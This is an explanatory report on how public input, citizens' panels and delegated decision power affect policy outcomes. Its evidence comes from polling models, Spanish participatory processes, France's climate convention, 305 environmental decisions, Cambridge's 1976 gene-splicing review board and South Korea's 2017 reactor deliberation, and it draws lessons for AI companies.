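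In 2008 John Morgan and Phillip Stocken applied this reasoning to polls. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) sets out the assumptions. Nobody knows the true state of the world, but each citizen has a private clue that points one of two ways. Citizens also differ in ideology, so even if they all knew the truth, some would want a higher policy than the policymaker and some a lower one. The policymaker, who has the median ideology, asks a known number of people for one of two answers and then picks a policy on a scale.

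Under these assumptions, citizens will all answer honestly only if the poll is fairly small and their ideologies are fairly similar. For example, a respondent might want a safety rule 5 points stricter, on a 100-point scale, than the policymaker would choose, and have a clue suggesting that the product is safe. In a poll of a few people, falsely reporting danger might move the rule by 20 points. That would make it 15 points too strict for her instead of 5 points too lax, so she tells the truth. In a poll of thousands, the same lie would move the rule only a tiny fraction of a point in the direction she wants, so she does better by lying.

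Large polls can still be useful. If there are enough citizens on both sides of the policymaker, the centrists answer honestly while the extremists give whichever answer suits their ideology. As the poll grows, the share of honest respondents shrinks towards zero, but their number keeps rising. A policymaker who understands this pattern can in principle recover everything the citizens know, unless the policymaker's own ideology is far from everyone else's.

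Ordinary polling statistics make no such correction. The usual margin of error covers only random sampling error, and Morgan and Stocken show that taking strategic answers at face value misstates the margin of error and produces biased estimates. Few people probably work through this logic when a pollster calls. The model is more plausible for organised groups answering an open consultation, since they have a stake in the result and staff to think about tactics.

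Levit and Malenko (2010), in *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, modelled shareholder votes that a company's management may disregard. In their model, these votes fail to convey shareholders' views when the interests of management and shareholders are not closely aligned, whereas binding votes always convey some information.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if every shareholder wants only what is best for the company. A proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of 11 shareholders has a private opinion about it that is right 60% of the time. The shareholders want to adopt the proposal if it is more likely good than bad, but the management dislikes it and wants to be 90% sure it is good. If everyone votes honestly, eight votes in favour make the proposal 88% likely to be good and nine make it 94% likely, so the management adopts it only if at least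 nine shareholders vote for it.

A shareholder who privately thinks the proposal is bad will still vote for it. Her vote matters only if exactly eight of the other ten vote in favour, and in that case the proposal is 88% likely to be good, even after she counts her own doubts. Every other doubter reasons the same way, so the vote is unanimous, and the management learns nothing from it and rejects the proposal. In a binding majority vote, her vote would matter only if the others split five to five. The proposal would then be 60% likely to be bad, given her doubts, so she would vote honestly.

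A threat of sanctions can restore some of the lost information. Levit and Malenko consider an activist investor who may start a proxy fight, a contest for shareholders' votes over who sits on the board. The activist makes the vote more informative only if the activist's interests conflict substantially with those of other shareholders. This may be because proxy fights are expensive. An activist who wants exactly what other shareholders want would start one only after a lopsided vote, so a doubter again has no reason to vote against. An activist who wants change more than other shareholders do would act on a weaker vote, which gives doubters a reason to vote against. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent might be a legislator or regulator ready to act on what a public panel says.

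Effort can also make input more credible. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) models protests and petitions as ways for citizens to signal what they know. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) adds the effort of taking part and noise in the turnout. In this model, people who find protesting very burdensome stay at home and people who enjoy it turn up, whatever they know. Those in between make turnout informative, because they turn up only if their information favours the cause. The effort of taking part therefore improves communication when the policymaker's bias is large. Noise damages communication, and beyond a certain level of noise no information gets through.

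This suggests that 300 people who each spent an evening describing their own experience may deserve more attention than 30,000 identical emails. But requiring that much time keeps away people who have little of it, so the input becomes more credible partly by becoming less representative. Letting people share information with each other first may also help. In experiments by Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (*Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*), sharing information within social groups reduced the damage that a strong conflict of interest did to policymakers' choices.

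### Which proposals survive

Most public advice is more detailed than a yes or a no, so deciders can choose the parts they like. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Font, Smith and colleagues followed 571 proposals from 39 participatory processes that Spanish municipalities ran between 2007 and 2011. They checked documents and interviewed officials, politicians and participants in 2014 to find out what had happened to each proposal. They recorded a failure if a town accepted a proposal and then did nothing.

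Towns fully implemented about 36% of the proposals, changed or partly implemented 32%, and rejected or abandoned the other 32%. They fully implemented all the proposals from four of the 39 processes, some from 32, and none from three. A statistical model estimated how each characteristic changed a proposal's chances, holding the others constant.

| Characteristic | Chance of rejection | Chance of full implementation |
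|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and responsible officials both strongly support it | 20% | 46% |
| At least one of them does not | 50% | 17% |
| Low cost | 21% | 49% |
| High cost | 44% | 24% |
| Fits existing policy | 24% | 42% |
| Challenges existing policy | 40% | 26% |
| Process had facilitators, outside consultants and good information | 23% | 45% |
| Process had none of these | 44% | 24% |
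| Came from participatory budgeting | 19% | 51% |
| Came from another type of process | 36% | 30% |

Internal support was the strongest predictor. Hindsight may explain some of this link, since officials may remember supporting whatever the town ended up doing. The town's size, income and experience with participation made no significant difference, and neither did having a participation plan.

Font and colleagues interpret the pattern as cherry-picking. The share of proposals adopted certainly overstates the public's influence, because a town might have carried out a cheap proposal anyway if it fit existing policy and already had officials' support. But Font and colleagues didn't assess whether the proposals were any good, so the figures can't show whether a town rejected a proposal because it was expensive and badly designed or because officials didn't want to hear criticism. Proposals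 from well-run processes were more likely to be adopted, which is encouraging, but a council that pays for facilitators may have been more willing to listen from the start.

France's climate convention tests what happens when a decision-maker promises not to pick and choose among recommendations. The convention brought together 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to find ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. According to the CESE, the state advisory council that organised it, they worked for more than eight months and delivered their report in June 2020. The report contained 149 proposals. Natura Sciences reports that President Emmanuel Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146 "sans filtre" (unfiltered).

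When a French parliamentary committee began work on a climate bill in early 2021, its chair told members of the citizens' convention that the bill stemmed from their proposals (Assemblée nationale, 2021). The government had already altered many of those proposals. The citizens wanted to make ecocide, or severe damage to the environment, a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence. They also wanted to tie the tax allowance for driving to a car's carbon dioxide emissions. The government instead announced a separate scale for electric cars, which had still not taken effect when the campaign network Réseau Action Climat reviewed the measure.

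A third change is less clearly a dilution. The citizens had asked for a carbon score on all consumer products and services, and the bill made it part of a wider environmental label. Two experts who commented on the bill in the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021) thought this would help prevent carbon cuts from coming at the expense of other environmental concerns, such as natural resources. How many proposals the government adopted depends on how one classifies changes like these.

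Members gave the government's handling of ecocide an average mark of 2.7 out of 10. A source at the environment ministry replied that the low marks were no surprise and that the government had been open about its disagreement on ecocide. The marks are good evidence that members felt let down, but not that their version was better, since people rarely prefer someone else's edit of their own work. The promise was too vague for anyone to say clearly whether it was kept. Turning a proposal into a bill leaves ministers plenty of choices that they can describe as technical.

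### Getting deciders to listen

Decision-makers can be required to respond to advice while remaining free to reject it. American courts, for example, require federal agencies to answer significant comments on a proposed rule, and can send the rule back if an agency doesn't. A company could go further and publish the chief executive's estimate before the panel reported, the panel's estimate, and her final estimate. If she moved from 10% to 19% after the panel estimated 40%, anyone could see that and ask her why.

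A company's duty to respond to public advice is only as strong as the penalty for a bad response. Without a penalty, the company will probably write a long document that dismisses any advice it dislikes as impractical.

Asking the public before anyone has fixed the options should reduce the discounting of advice more directly. A decider who has not yet formed an estimate cannot favour it over the advice, and a plan is easier to change before staff have built anything. But with no earlier plan to compare against, nobody can tell whether the input changed the decision. A separate team could provide a comparison by writing down what the company would do without consultation, and not showing it to the decider until she has decided.

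The remaining option is to give away some of the power to decide. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes six Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The "authority" in the table is whoever holds the power at the start, such as a company or a regulator.

| Level | Role of the democratic process |
|---|---|
| L0 | None. The authority decides alone. |
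| L1 | It informs the authority, which interprets the results as it likes. |
| L2 | It produces a complete decision that takes effect by default, unless the authority amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | It produces a binding decision, provided that this is feasible and within the agreed scope. |
| L4 | As L3, but the process also starts automatically when a set condition is met, not just when the authority feels like asking. |
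| L5 | It also decides when and how to use such processes, within a system of checks and balances. |

A single body can operate at different levels. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, and Ovadya and colleagues place them at L4. Its broader policy advice is non-binding and therefore only L1. The levels measure how much power the authority has given up, not how democratic or competent the recipient is, so the board's rulings can be at L4 even though it was not designed to represent the public.

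L2 is probably the most interesting level for high-stakes decisions, because a recommendation takes effect if the chief executive does nothing, whereas at L1 it fails. If the company may veto whatever it considers unwise, L2 is hardly different from L1, but if it may veto only what is illegal, technically impossible or shown by new evidence to be dangerous, it has given up real power. Macron's promise sounded like L2 with three vetoes, but he had set no criteria for later changes, and the result was closer to L1.

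The Spanish figures offer some support for partial delegation. Participatory budgeting usually distributes money that a town has already committed, and about half of its proposals were adopted unchanged, compared with 30% from other processes. Nearly a fifth were not adopted at all, though. Higher uptake also doesn't show that the resulting policies were better. Comparisons of environmental decisions test more directly whether delegating power improves results.

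### Reasons to let deciders refuse

Ovadya and colleagues themselves warn that an authority bound to a weak process may have to carry out a poor decision. They ask, among other things, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether outsiders can manipulate the process, and whether the authority can legally and technically bind itself. A process that fails on these points may still produce useful advice. The authority can also limit what it gives up, for instance by making a decision binding for only two years.

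Decision-makers may also know things the public does not. A company can't show a citizens' panel the details of an unpatched security hole, and a test may fail the week after the panel ends. In the earlier example, a chief executive who has seen reliable results that the panel has not may be right to give the panel's 40% a weight well below one half. But a decision-maker can always claim to have secret information, and the public can't check. An outside assessor with access to the results could check, and the company could agree not to reject a panel's recommendation because of secret information unless the assessor confirms it.

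Accountability is another reason to keep a panel's advice non-binding. Voters can remove a minister and a board can dismiss a chief executive, but a panel chosen by lot dissolves after its last session. If the panel's decision were binding and turned out badly, it would be hard to say who should answer for it. The chief executive would blame the panel, and the panel would say it relied on the company's briefing. This argument assumes that someone holds the decision-maker to account, so it is weaker for a founder who controls the board, and weaker still for harms to people who are neither customers nor voters.

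Levit and Malenko found that a non-binding vote sometimes conveys shareholders' expectations better than a binding one, and that shareholders might therefore prefer their proposals to be non-binding even if they could make them binding.

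## Environmental decisions: 305 cases compared

Environmental policy is a good test of whether giving outsiders a say changes what governments decide, because researchers have published accounts of more than 2,000 such decisions. A group that formed at Leuphana University Lüneburg in Germany converted several hundred of these accounts into numerical data. In *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?*, Newig, Challies and colleagues compared 305 plans, agreements and permits from 22 Western democracies. They concluded that the design of a participatory process affects how strict the resulting provisions are, and that the most reliable predictor of strict provisions is how much power participants receive.

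The participants included companies and campaign groups as well as ordinary citizens, so the results are about participation in general more than public input alone.

### Turning case studies into numbers

Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the database for this case survey in *Learning in participatory environmental governance*. They searched for studies published up to 2014 in English, German, French or Spanish, covering Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and found over 3,300 texts. After discarding those with too little information, they had 639 usable cases and drew 307 at random. Two turned out to be duplicates, so later papers have 305. The cases range from ordinary administrative procedures with hardly any participation to decisions that officials and outsiders made together, so the less participatory cases serve as the comparison group.

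Three trained coders independently read each case, scored it on 259 variables, mostly from 0 to 4, and rated their confidence in each score. They then met to correct mistakes but did not have to agree. The researchers averaged the three scores, weighting each by the coder's confidence. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 with confidence ratings of 1, 1 and 3 would average (1 + 2 + 9)/5 = 2.4.

"More participatory" could mean any of three things:

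- Representation: how closely the participants mirrored the interests present in the public, and whether the groups they spoke for accepted them as representatives.
- Communication: how much information flowed to and from participants, whether there was real dialogue, and whether people met face to face.
- Delegated power: how far the process allowed participants to develop and determine the decision.

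A process can score high on one of these and low on another. *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance* (Newig, Challies and colleagues, 2017) points out that a referendum gives voters a lot of power with almost no collaboration.

The coders scored the environmental standard of each decision from −4 to +4. Zero means the decision made no difference compared with business as usual, +4 means it came close to the best achievable result for the environment, and −4 means it came close to the worst. The score measures the decision's intended effect on the environment, not its actual effect.

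The researchers drew cases at random, so they couldn't hand-pick them, but they could draw only from decisions that somebody had already written about. Newig and colleagues acknowledge that most environmental decisions never appear in scholarly publications. If scholars prefer to write about successful round tables and scandalous permits granted behind closed doors, participation will look better than it is.

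The coders' scores were fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests they read the texts in similar ways, but the texts themselves could be wrong. All three coders relied on the same narrative, so if a friendly process led an author to write too favorable an account, it could mislead all of them. The researchers judged this distortion small because most authors had assessed the agreements themselves instead of relying on participants' opinions. That reduces the risk, but a friendly process could still have influenced the authors' own assessments.

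### Power mattered more than breadth

The 2019 paper reports how strongly each feature predicted the environmental standard when the others stayed the same. The figures below come from 276 cases and are in standard deviations. In the first row, one standard deviation more delegated power went with an environmental standard that was 0.21 standard deviations higher.

| Feature | Associated change in environmental standard | Statistically significant? |
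|---|---|---|
| Power delegated to participants | +0.21 | Yes |
| Trust among participants and towards government | +0.20 | Yes |
| Cooperative attitudes | +0.19 | Yes |
| Structured methods, including professional facilitation | +0.10 | No |
| Intensity of communication | +0.07 | No |
| Representation of interests outside government | −0.10 | No |
| Diversity of interests | −0.09 | No |

An effect of 0.21 is modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would move a decision up from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile. The features in the model, including three that the table omits, together explain about a third of the variation between cases.

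The bottom two rows are evidence against the idea that a wider range of voices will by itself produce stricter rules. This may be partly because an open process lets in everyone, including people who want to build on the wetland. The 2017 paper notes that environmental groups often depend on volunteers, who struggle to attend meetings during working hours, and that local decisions tend to favour economic development over the environment.

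Who took part mattered because of what they wanted. *Participation improves environmental governance*, an earlier analysis of 250 cases by Jager, Challies and colleagues, found that strong decisions went with the representation of particular interests, such as conservation, and not with untargeted inclusion. The 305-case comparison also found that participants' environmental stance was a strong predictor, though its strength varied a lot with the context. Conservationists can be expected to recommend conservation, so whoever chooses the participants partly chooses the answer. That is a reason to choose them by lot or to publish how the organisers selected them.

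### The agency's own goals

Agencies usually decide how participatory a process will be. Agencies that want strict rules may also favor round tables, in which case strict rules would be more common where round tables were used, even if the round tables had no effect.

The figures in the table do not account for the authority's environmental goals. When Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019) added these goals to their analysis of the cases, which then numbered 307, in *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, most of the high correlations between participation and environmental standards largely disappeared. Delegated power still had a significant effect, but the only forms of communication that did were sophisticated ones such as deliberation. Citizens' representation had no significant effect on conservation, but it was associated with better provisions for environmental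 health.

The later comparison of 305 cases sounds much more positive. Newig and colleagues report robust evidence that key design features affect the environmental standard, even after controlling for the agency's goals. They also find that intensive communication predicts stricter provisions on conservation, but not on health.

Removing the two duplicates probably doesn't explain the change. In a correction to another paper from the project, Jager, Newig and colleagues (2021) reran their analysis without the duplicates. The effects in the main model moved by at most about 0.04, and the same ones were significant. A different choice of variables could explain more, since the results depend on which other characteristics the model holds constant.

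The difference between the two accounts may also be smaller than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that delegated power has a correlation of 0.5 with strict standards, and that the agency's goals have a correlation of 0.7 with strict standards and 0.6 with delegated power. Holding the goals constant reduces the coefficient for delegated power from 0.5 to (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.6²) = 0.125. This removes three quarters of the association, but with 305 cases the remaining coefficient is still statistically significant. It would be fair to say either that the association largely disappeared or that the evidence for an effect remained after controlling for the agency's goals.

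The finding on delegated power appears in both analyses, so it is the most reliable one. But the control for agency goals is only as good as the coders' ability to identify those goals from a published narrative. An agency's willingness to share power may reflect a commitment that the coders missed, which could explain some of the remaining effect.

### Did the participants know something?

Participation is usually expected to help because local people know things officials don't. The 2019 paper tested this by measuring several kinds of learning, including how much local knowledge and new ideas had entered the decision. Decisions that included more of them had higher environmental standards, but the link was no longer significant once the model included the design of the process, trust and the other features. The coefficient for delegated power fell only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.18. The kinds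 of learning the researchers measured therefore explained little of the link between delegated power and environmental standards.

Kochskämper (2021) found a similar pattern in *Understanding Learning in Water Governance*, a closer study of eight individual participatory planning processes under European water law. Participants understood the issues better afterward, but their learning contributed little to effective results.

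However, her thesis also reprints a paper in which the group analysed the 305 cases with a different statistical model, one that traces chains of causes. In that analysis, participation seemed to work partly by bringing participants' perspectives closer together and partly by building their skills and knowledge. The finding about skills and knowledge is hard to reconcile with the 2019 result, since both come from nearly identical data. The group's evidence that delegated power goes with stricter decisions is stronger than its evidence about why.

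### From recommendation to binding decision

A participatory process often ends with recommendations that politicians must still decide whether to adopt. *From Participation to Policy-Making*, by Challies, Newig and colleagues, found in preliminary results that the binding decisions were, on average, slightly less favourable to the environment than the recommendations behind them.

The final decision matched the recommendation more closely when organisers had actively drawn on what participants knew. Most of the other factors tested made no significant difference. In the Spanish towns, by contrast, cost and support inside the town hall strongly predicted which proposals survived. But the Spanish study followed individual proposals, and a plan can lose its most expensive item while keeping its overall level of ambition.

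Politicians were less likely to adopt recommendations in "not in my back yard" disputes, where a few people would bear the burden of something that benefits many, such as a waste site. In the 2019 conference analysis, these were among the cases in which citizens' representation was associated with higher environmental standards. Participation may therefore have affected recommendations most in the disputes where politicians were least inclined to follow them. The politicians were not necessarily wrong, because someone has to represent the people elsewhere who need the waste site.

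There is less evidence on what happened after adoption. In the 250-case analysis, collaboration was more strongly linked to implementation in North America than in Europe. *Can participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues, 2017) compared three water-planning cases more closely. The most effective plans and implementation came from a well-facilitated process with two-way dialogue, in which stakeholders made voluntary commitments. Three cases are too few to tell which of these features was responsible.

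### Two American reviews

Before the German project, American researchers worried that stakeholders would ignore the science and sacrifice technical quality to reach agreement. Beierle (2002), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, tested this by reviewing 239 published cases. His measures of quality included whether stakeholders had improved the decision over the status quo and whether they had added new information, ideas or analysis. According to the working-paper version, most cases contained evidence that they had, and there was little reason to fear low-quality decisions.

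This answers the worry that participation wrecks decisions, but it doesn't show that participation improves them. All 239 cases involved stakeholders, so they include no decisions that officials made alone for comparison. Improving on the status quo is also a low bar, since officials working alone would presumably have tried to do the same. Whether stakeholders added new information is a better test, and it is close to the condition that outsiders contribute something the deciders lack. Beierle and Cayford, who used the same cases, listed the substantive quality of decisions as a separate goal from building trust, resolving conflict, educating the public and incorporating its values.

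In a 2008 review of the wider literature, published by the National Academies, the US National Research Council concluded that participation, when done well, improves both the quality and the legitimacy of environmental decisions. It judged quality largely by whether the process identified the concerns of those affected and the available options, considered the likely effects and their uncertainties, and used the best available knowledge. These criteria come closer to measuring decision quality than a strictness score does, but a process can meet them and still end in a poor choice. The conclusion also depends heavily on the condition that participation is done well. The review cites Beierle's work, so it is not fully independent confirmation of his results.

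### Stricter is not always better

The German scale measures only how far a decision favours the environment. Suppose a permit closes a quarry to protect a common type of grassland, and the nearby town loses its main employer. The permit could score close to +4, although many of the people affected, and perhaps most ecologists, would think it a bad trade. Of the five tests of quality, the scale partly measures coverage of risks, but it is of little use for judging accuracy, the values of those affected or whether anyone can carry the decision out.

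A stricter standard is an improvement where existing rules are too weak. Weak rules may well be common in environmental policy, since polluters often have more money and staff than the people harmed by the pollution. In such cases, delegated power could improve decisions by counteracting the influence of a well-organised interest. But this argument depends on the existing rules being too weak, which the 305 cases don't test. On a similar scale, an AI company whose panel persuaded it to delay every release by a year would be rated as cautious, whether or not the delay prevented any harm.

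### What could carry over to AI

The warning about agencies' goals also applies to AI companies. A company that is already cautious may be more likely both to convene a public panel and to hold back a risky model. Comparing it with a company that does neither would make the panel seem responsible for the effects of the company's own caution, unless someone had recorded the company's plans before the panel met.

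The result on delegated power suggests that a company would gain more from letting a panel's recommendation take effect by default than from inviting another 10,000 people to comment. The effect is modest, though, and it comes from public authorities, which answer to voters and courts in ways that a private company doesn't.

Methods for handling information probably transfer best to AI decisions, since they depend little on the subject. In the 2019 paper, structured methods of collecting and combining what participants knew were the strongest predictor of whether local knowledge and new ideas reached the decision (0.46). With the use of these methods held constant, more intensive communication was associated with slightly less local knowledge and fewer new ideas reaching the decision (−0.16). This suggests that a consultation on AI would benefit more from asking specific questions and having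 a facilitator work through the answers than from holding more meetings.

Other benefits depend on people's local knowledge and cooperation. Anglers and farmers can see where a river runs dry, and farmers can carry out part of a water plan on their own land, so their agreement helps put the plan into practice. Rules about how nurses and teachers use an AI tool also depend on their knowledge and cooperation. But people don't learn whether a model can hack into a bank by living near a data centre, and the company can withhold a model without anyone else's cooperation.

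## Lay panels on hazardous technology: gene splicing in Cambridge and reactors in South Korea

The comparison of 305 environmental decisions could measure how strict a decision was, but not whether it needed to be strict. Two cases allow a closer look at the quality of a decision. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a few residents whether Harvard and MIT could safely splice genes there. In 2017 South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Experts disagreed about the dangers in both cases, and both panels let the technology go ahead.

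### The scientists' own meeting

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put foreign genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared they might create a new disease or spread genes from cancer viruses. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried it most. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work.

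Fredrickson (1991) describes the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued the federal rules that followed, so he was not a detached observer. Berg had the final say over the invitations. Apart from a few lawyers and 16 journalists, nearly everyone he invited was a leading molecular biologist. On the last morning, the participants agreed that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had wanted to lift the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

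In hindsight, the rules the scientists wrote for themselves look too strict, if anything, though one might expect such rules to be too lax. Nobody relaxed them substantially until the end of 1978, and Fredrickson notes that none of the feared hazards had appeared in the 15 years or so after the meeting.

The meeting did worse at including relevant expertise and viewpoints. A British bacteriologist, Ephraim Anderson, asked the members of one working group whether they had handled organisms that can cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. A French participant thought ecologists were missing. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent and could have improved the discussion of that threat. Science for the People,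 a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the participants never formally discussed it.

According to Botelho's *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (2019), scholars of science have long criticised Asilomar as insular. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky suggested that the organisers could have sought nominations from specialists in infectious disease and participants from groups concerned with workers' health. As Fredrickson reports, Krimsky also conceded that a more open process might have lost control of the issues.

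### Cambridge stops the research

Asilomar dealt with how to do the experiments safely, but hardly with where to do them or whether the neighbours should have a say. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts how these questions arose in Cambridge. In February 1976 Harvard placed a small newspaper notice about a public meeting on plans to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, although Harvard wanted the space for a P3 laboratory, with the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and in June a local weekly ran a cover story about it.

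The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who regularly picked fights with Harvard, called public hearings. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room didn't understand their abbreviations. He also asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory somewhere nobody lived.

On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* says the halt covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 containment, while Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work. The council extended the halt twice, until February 1977.

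The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained how he chose its members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

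Sullivan instead approached residents from different parts of the city, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. Another member was Krimsky, whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People. Sullivan picked the members himself instead of drawing lots, so the board was not a mini-public, and its value depended on what the members learned and how they reasoned.

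The board members met twice a week for four months, Cambridge Day reports. They heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The board could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' own safety committees and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants. It ran its hearings like a court, and Scheffler quotes its standard of proof, which required the research to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

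### What the board added

The board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with additional safeguards. The council passed them by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977. Vellucci voted in favour only after the council had defeated his proposal for a complete ban, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) contains the full rules, including these:

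- All P3 experiments had to use EK2 organisms, which are weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. The ordinance banned any experiment for which the NIH required more containment than P3 and EK2 together.
- Laboratories had to train all their staff, test the bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to monitor whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' bodies, including their intestines.
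- Each institution's safety committee was to include technicians and at least one outsider from the community, whom a city health board should approve.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. Violators risked a fine of $200 a day and closure.

Few of these ideas seem to have been the board's own. In Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, the board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, says that the extra restrictions came from other groups' reports and that a University of Michigan study first proposed the EK2 rule. Still, the board gave the council a selection of safeguards that eight people had spent months checking and that the councillors probably would not have put together themselves.

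Some of the safeguards match concerns raised by people lower in the laboratory hierarchy. In spring 1976, Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, students and others at MIT and drawn attention to poor training, missing health services and weak enforcement of safety rules. The board's additions cover all three. This is good evidence that Cambridge considered risks that a meeting of senior scientists had paid less attention to.

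Experts on both sides also respected the board's work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board for educating itself and for its sober judgement. Meselson, who supported the research, was impressed too. Wald's praise is stronger evidence than Meselson's because the board had just decided against him.

### Did Cambridge decide well?

Allowing the research looks right, given both what happened later and the evidence available at the time. The value of the EK2 rule is less clear. Meselson thought EK2 organisms in a P3 laboratory would be safe enough for P4 experiments, and doubted that any of the other 12 NIH-funded sites had such a rule. If he was right about those sites, the rule probably prevented no harm, since the feared hazards didn't appear there either. But the board could not have known that in 1976. Hayes defended the rule as a precaution against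 the NIH moving some P4 experiments down to P3, and thought it would cause researchers little trouble.

Cambridge's restrictions caused some researchers a lot of trouble. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT and an organiser of the Asilomar conference, complained that the city forbade work he wanted to do and that NIH rules allowed. According to Scheffler, Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own P3 laboratory was ready.

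The board wrote that the possible loss of grants or researchers had never been an issue in its deliberations, which is some evidence that it resisted self-interest. However, people who lose nothing when research stops may also give too little weight to its benefits, including those for future patients, who had no one to speak for them.

The ordinance did address a risk that the federal rules did not cover. The NIH guidelines bound only researchers with federal grants, while the ordinance applied to every experiment in the city, including those of private companies. But it was written for academic research, and companies needed bacterial cultures many times larger. When the biotechnology firm Biogen wanted to move to Cambridge in 1980, the board had to reconvene to consider production on that scale.

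Biogen's enquiry also revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the rules in 1978. By the spring of 1979, the committee meant to enforce them had lost too many members to do so. Cambridge therefore did poorly in these years on the test of whether anyone can carry the decision out. It passed a revised ordinance in 1981, and the later text in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still ties gene-splicing work to NIH guidelines.

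The board was trying to protect public health, but the rules may have unintentionally helped the industry too. Biogen's internal documents, which Scheffler quotes, describe Cambridge as a place where the battle had already been fought, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. The Genetics Institute, another young company, gave up a site in Somerville, which had no such rules, after residents and officials there resisted. Firms also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so it is unclear how much the ordinance contributed to Cambridge's success as a centre of biotechnology.

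### South Korea's reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6 (also spelled Shin-Kori). The work was 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won, about $1.4 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Moon's government suspended construction instead of cancelling the reactors, and appointed a committee to organise a public deliberation. Moon promised to respect its recommendation, Aju Daily reports.

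The committee telephoned 20,006 people and then selected 500 at random, taking account of demographics. An orientation on 16 September drew 478 of them, and 471 took part in the final vote. Losing only seven people over a month is impressive, and it matters because a panel can become biased if those who find it tedious or hostile drop out. The people who were willing to join may still have differed from those who were not.

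According to Participedia, the committee posted a 70-page sourcebook to the participants on 28 September. The committee wrote one chapter on the process and another on nuclear power and its history in Korea, and each side wrote a chapter of arguments. *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), in The Diplomat, describes how the participants heard lectures by rival experts, questioned them and talked in small groups. The final session lasted from 13 to 15 October.

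There were four surveys, beginning with the telephone interviews. In the last one, 59.5% of participants (about 280 people) wanted to resume construction and 40.5% (about 191) wanted to abandon it. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* reports a margin of error of 3.6 points, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the majority. That margin applies to what South Koreans would think after the same month of study, not to what they thought without it.

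It is less certain how opinion changed before that result. Environmental Progress' *Victory! Pro-Nuclear Win in South Korea Gives Momentum to Atomic Humanists Everywhere* (2017) cites unnamed sources who said that support for the reactors grew with each survey, and that people in their twenties and thirties changed their minds more than older people did. Environmental Progress campaigns for nuclear power, so this account needs some caution. Even if support did grow each time, the growth may have come from undecided people making up their minds rather than from opponents changing sides.

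Moon accepted the result and said that the government would quickly resume construction, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. This is an unusually clear case of uptake, because he had publicly pledged to do the opposite of what the panel recommended. Unlike Emmanuel Macron's promise to France's climate convention, Moon's promise to resume construction was easy to check, because anyone could see whether builders were pouring concrete at Shin-Gori.

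### A choice with no score

The panel could tell the government what informed citizens valued, though it probably knew nothing about reactors that the government didn't. The committee said that a stable electricity supply was a main reason for the vote. Weighing a steady supply against a small chance of a terrible accident is a question of value, so the panel had no correct answer to find.

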